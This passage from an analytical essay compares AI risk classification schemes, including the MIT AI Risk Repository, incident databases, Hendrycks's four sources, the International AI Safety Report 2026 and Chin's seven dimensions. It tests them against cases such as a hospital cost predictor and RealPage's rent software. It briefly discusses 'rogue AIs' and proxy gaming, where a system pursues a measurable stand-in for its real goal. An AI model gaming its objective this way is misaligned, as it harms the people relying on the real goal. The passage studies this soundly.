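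Two labels fit a case when different people contribute to the harm in different ways, as when one government buys tracking software to disarm its rival and the other governments want only defence. Labelling each party's part in the harm therefore seems better than looking for one label for the whole case.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Seven rows are weak evidence of how often such schemes fail, especially since some were chosen because they are awkward. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a much larger collection. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and coded them by cause. Their causal scheme has three parts, each with an "Other" option.

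| Part of the scheme | Shares of the coded risks | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI system 42%, human 38% | 21% |
| Intent: whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | About 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13% | 25% |

The team could not code 14% of the 1,725 risks, mostly because the source gave too little information or had listed something that wasn't a risk. About 30% of the remaining 1,480 have no clear intent, so the coders could assign an intent to only about 1,040, or 60% of the original total. *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), an earlier version by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, has a similar share, with 31% coded as "Other" for intent.

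Vague writing probably explains much of this, because the coders recorded each risk as its source presented it and did not guess at intent that the source left out. The "Other" option for entity is more informative because it includes risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting, and most of the cases in the table belong there. A coder who had to choose between "human" and "AI" for the cost predictor could defend either, since people picked the label and the tool used its score to put patients forward automatically.

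The definition of "intentional" also differs from the everyday one. An outcome counts as intentional if somebody expected it while pursuing a goal, even if they would have preferred to avoid it. This gives a definite place to foreseen side effects, which the three categories lack. But it also gives Facebook's ranking after the warnings the same code as a molecule designed to poison people.

One person coded each risk, with team discussion where needed. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users would sort risks the same way. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) partly checked the repository's other scheme, which sorts risks into seven domains such as misinformation and misuse. They had a language model reclassify the repository's risks, and its labels matched the human coding 83% of the time.

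Many of the mismatches were not clear errors. One entry concerns an ideal system that somebody uses "for a purpose unintended by its creators". The repository puts it under the failures and limitations of AI systems, while the language model classified it as misuse. The entry would describe hostile use of the drug-design program quite well, and the language model's classification seems better.

### Coding incidents by intent

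Researchers have also sorted real events. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near misses involving AI, and it displays the results of several coding schemes. One of these, *CSETv0*, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Two annotators independently classified each incident under the scheme. Of 100 incidents, they labelled 72 as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear.

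The AI Incident Database's page for its *MIT* scheme lists 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones and 12 others, classified automatically with the repository's causal categories. The intentional share is 42%, compared with 4% in the older set. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview*, which also relies on a language model, now puts that share at about half.

Some of the difference arises because the larger set includes many scams and deepfakes. Its biggest domain is malicious actors and misuse, with 283 incidents. But the two schemes also define intent differently. In CSETv0, an incident is an accident if the harm came from the system acting unexpectedly, and "deliberate or expected" if the system behaved more or less as at least one responsible party expected. The cost predictor behaved just as its manufacturer expected, so it would count as deliberate or expected. Under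 the MIT definition, the same undisputed facts would make the case unintentional, because nobody expected the outcome.

The share of unclear cases also drops, from 24% to about 1%. The newer reports may contain more detail. A language model may also pick an answer where a careful person would call the case unclear, which would make the automatic figures look more certain than they are.

Very little is known about how often people agree when they code incidents by intent. The closest thing to a direct test is a small pilot in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents, but the pilot pooled their ratings for entity, intent and timing into one score. Timing is nearly always easy to classify, since 97% of the incidents in the larger set happened after deployment. Suppose the reviewers agreed on timing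 for all ten incidents, on entity for nine and on intent for only five. Their pooled agreement would be 24 out of 30, or 80%, and readers couldn't tell from that score that the reviewers had disagreed on intent for half the incidents.

The pilot shows that the reviewers at first disagreed on at least one causal question. All eight language models matched the reviewers' final consensus more often than the reviewers had initially matched each other. That would have been impossible if the reviewers had agreed on everything from the start.

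*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) comes nearer to the question but doesn't settle it. Two researchers coded incidents partly by whether the harm was intentional. They practised together on a tenth of the data, coded the rest separately, and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. This probably improves the final labels, but they don't show how often the two researchers initially disagreed.

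Other studies suggest that coders agree more readily about what happened than about why. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents and measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between two coders, apparently both automated, was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but only 0.66 to 0.84 for who had deployed the system. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, agreement was acceptable for the kind of harm but only moderate for how the system had failed. The researchers therefore treat every finding that depends on the failure codes as provisional.

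Intent is presumably harder still, because a news report can describe an injury without revealing what a manager knew. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable. Three years into the nH Predict lawsuit, the evidence about what the tool's managers knew is still in dispute, so a coder with a few press articles could only guess.

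Incident databases are also a poor place to look for structural harm. In the MIT results, two of the seven domains together account for at most 40 of the 988 incidents. One of the two covers socioeconomic and environmental harm, including competition between developers or states. In the 2024 version of the repository, that domain accounts for 19% of the risks that researchers had listed. The researchers may be worrying too much, but a database of events would miss much of this harm anyway, because people don't file incident reports about changes such as a rival navy becoming slightly more nervous.

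### Three other schemes

Several researchers have proposed replacing or refining the three categories. The cost predictor and submarine tracking are useful for comparing their schemes, because one company could fix the cost predictor but hardly anyone can fix submarine tracking alone. The table applies each scheme's definitions to cases it wasn't written for, so another reader might reasonably place some of them differently.

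| Scheme | Cost predictor | Submarine tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Four sources of catastrophic risk | Organisational risk | AI race, or malicious use by a state that wants to disarm its rival |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No good place, with malfunction the nearest | No good place, with systemic risk the nearest |
| Seven dimensions | Unintentional, competent, human and AI together, single-agent, linear, externalised, first-order | Mixed intent, competent, human, multi-agent, non-linear, externalised, second-order |

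Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues proposed the four sources in 2023: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They match these to intentional, environmental, accidental and internal causes. For narrow tools, the most useful addition is the organisational category, because it allows a company to be held responsible without claiming that it meant harm or that its software broke. "AI race" also describes the trouble between navies more concretely than "structural risk", although tracking software could frighten a rival even if only one side had it.

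"Rogue AIs" doesn't help classify tools without aims, and it could mislead. One mechanism Hendrycks and his colleagues discuss under that heading is proxy gaming, in which an AI system pursues a measurable stand-in for the real goal. A hospital's ranking software used cost as a stand-in for medical need, so someone sorting by mechanism might file it with the rogue AIs. The organisational category is also limited, because it covers accidents that better safety practices could prevent. A company may have excellent safety practices, learn from them what its product does, and carry on anyway.

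The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These look like misuse, accident and structural risk under other names, which makes the scheme easy for a policymaker to adopt. But it covers only general-purpose AI, and the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition discussed. The cost predictor is therefore out of scope both because it is a narrow tool and because its problem is bias.

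Even with a wider scope, the categories would fit narrow tools badly. The subheadings under malfunctions are reliability and loss of control, but the cost predictor was reliable at its task and under its users' control. The subheadings under systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. These describe where a harm falls, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test depends on who could have prevented it. If a single dominant company put many people out of work, that would be a systemic risk under these categories, even though one party could have prevented it.

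The most ambitious alternative does away with exclusive categories. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rates each risk on seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether the harm is intentional.
- Competency: whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from humans, AI or a combination.
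- Polarity: whether it involves a single agent or several interacting ones.
- Linearity: whether it follows a simple causal path or involves feedback and cascades.
- Reach: whether the effects stay with those directly involved or spill over to others.
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

The competency dimension adds the most for narrow tools. It separates how well the software performed from what anyone wanted, so the cost predictor can be classed as both unintentional and competent. None of the three original categories expresses that combination clearly. Polarity and linearity also split the structural label into two features that needn't occur together. For example, two pricing programs that learn to punish each other's discounts form a multi-agent system, but either seller could end the harm by switching its program off.

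However, intent still has only two settings, and the foreseen side effect again fits neither. The cost predictor's competency rating also depends on whose wishes count. It succeeded at predicting cost, as the manufacturer had asked, but failed to find the sickest patients, which a hospital might have wanted it to do.

Separate dimensions don't remove the need for judgement either. Chin rates the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mainly on people directly involved. Most people would say that a weapon used on strangers has effects well beyond the attacker. With three settings for entity and two for each of the other dimensions, there are 192 possible profiles, which is a lot for a regulator to learn. (The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since added Chin's paper to its repository, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's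 *Repository Update* (2025), so the scheme for improving on categories is now one more framework to categorise.)

Chin's scheme is the best of the three for describing a narrow tool, because a case can be mixed on one dimension and clear on the others. Hendrycks and his colleagues' scheme is better for quickly judging who should act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the least useful here, mainly because it focuses on a different kind of AI.

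### Sorting by remedy

The three original categories have a practical defence even if they don't sort every case neatly, because each points to a different remedy. Misuse calls for limits on access, accidents call for better engineering, and structural risks call for rules that bind everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly argues that causal categories help identify where to intervene, though it expects most real risks to combine several causes. On this view, a label that is wrong in some philosophical sense is still useful if it leads people to the right remedy.

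The defence works fairly well for drug design and submarine tracking. It also works for the cost predictor, as long as "better engineering" means more than greater accuracy.

The defence fails for rent-setting. If the government's allegations are true, the best label is misuse, so the remedy should be restricting access. RealPage would have to vet its customers and turn away landlords who wanted rents above the competitive level. But nearly every landlord would like higher rents, so there is no suspicious minority to exclude. The vetting would also be done by RealPage, which the government accused of designing the software to align rents. Chin's measures for intentional risks include know-your-customer checks, detection of malicious use and stronger security for the model, all of which RealPage could have adopted without changing any recommended rent.

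Classifying the case as structural would have pointed to a law covering all landlords, such as New York's. The federal settlement instead changed the software, which is an engineering remedy, although getting it took a lawsuit.

In the misuse cases, limiting access means limiting who may use the tool. The settlement instead limited what information the software could use, by cutting it off from competitors' recent data. A defender could call that an access limit too, but then changing the inputs to the cost predictor would also be one, and the labels would no longer correspond to different remedies.

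A label can't help people find a remedy if they choose the label only after they have found one. This counts against another reply, that the need for an engineering fix proves "misuse" was the wrong label.

Access controls are designed for cases where the developer and the harmful user are on opposite sides, such as a drug-design company and an intruder. That isn't the case in rent-setting, where the vendor and its customers both profit from the harm. There it is more useful to ask who could have prevented the harm, because the answer leads directly to RealPage. But that answer doesn't show what RealPage should have changed. To work that out, the government had to examine which data the software used and how its price floor worked.
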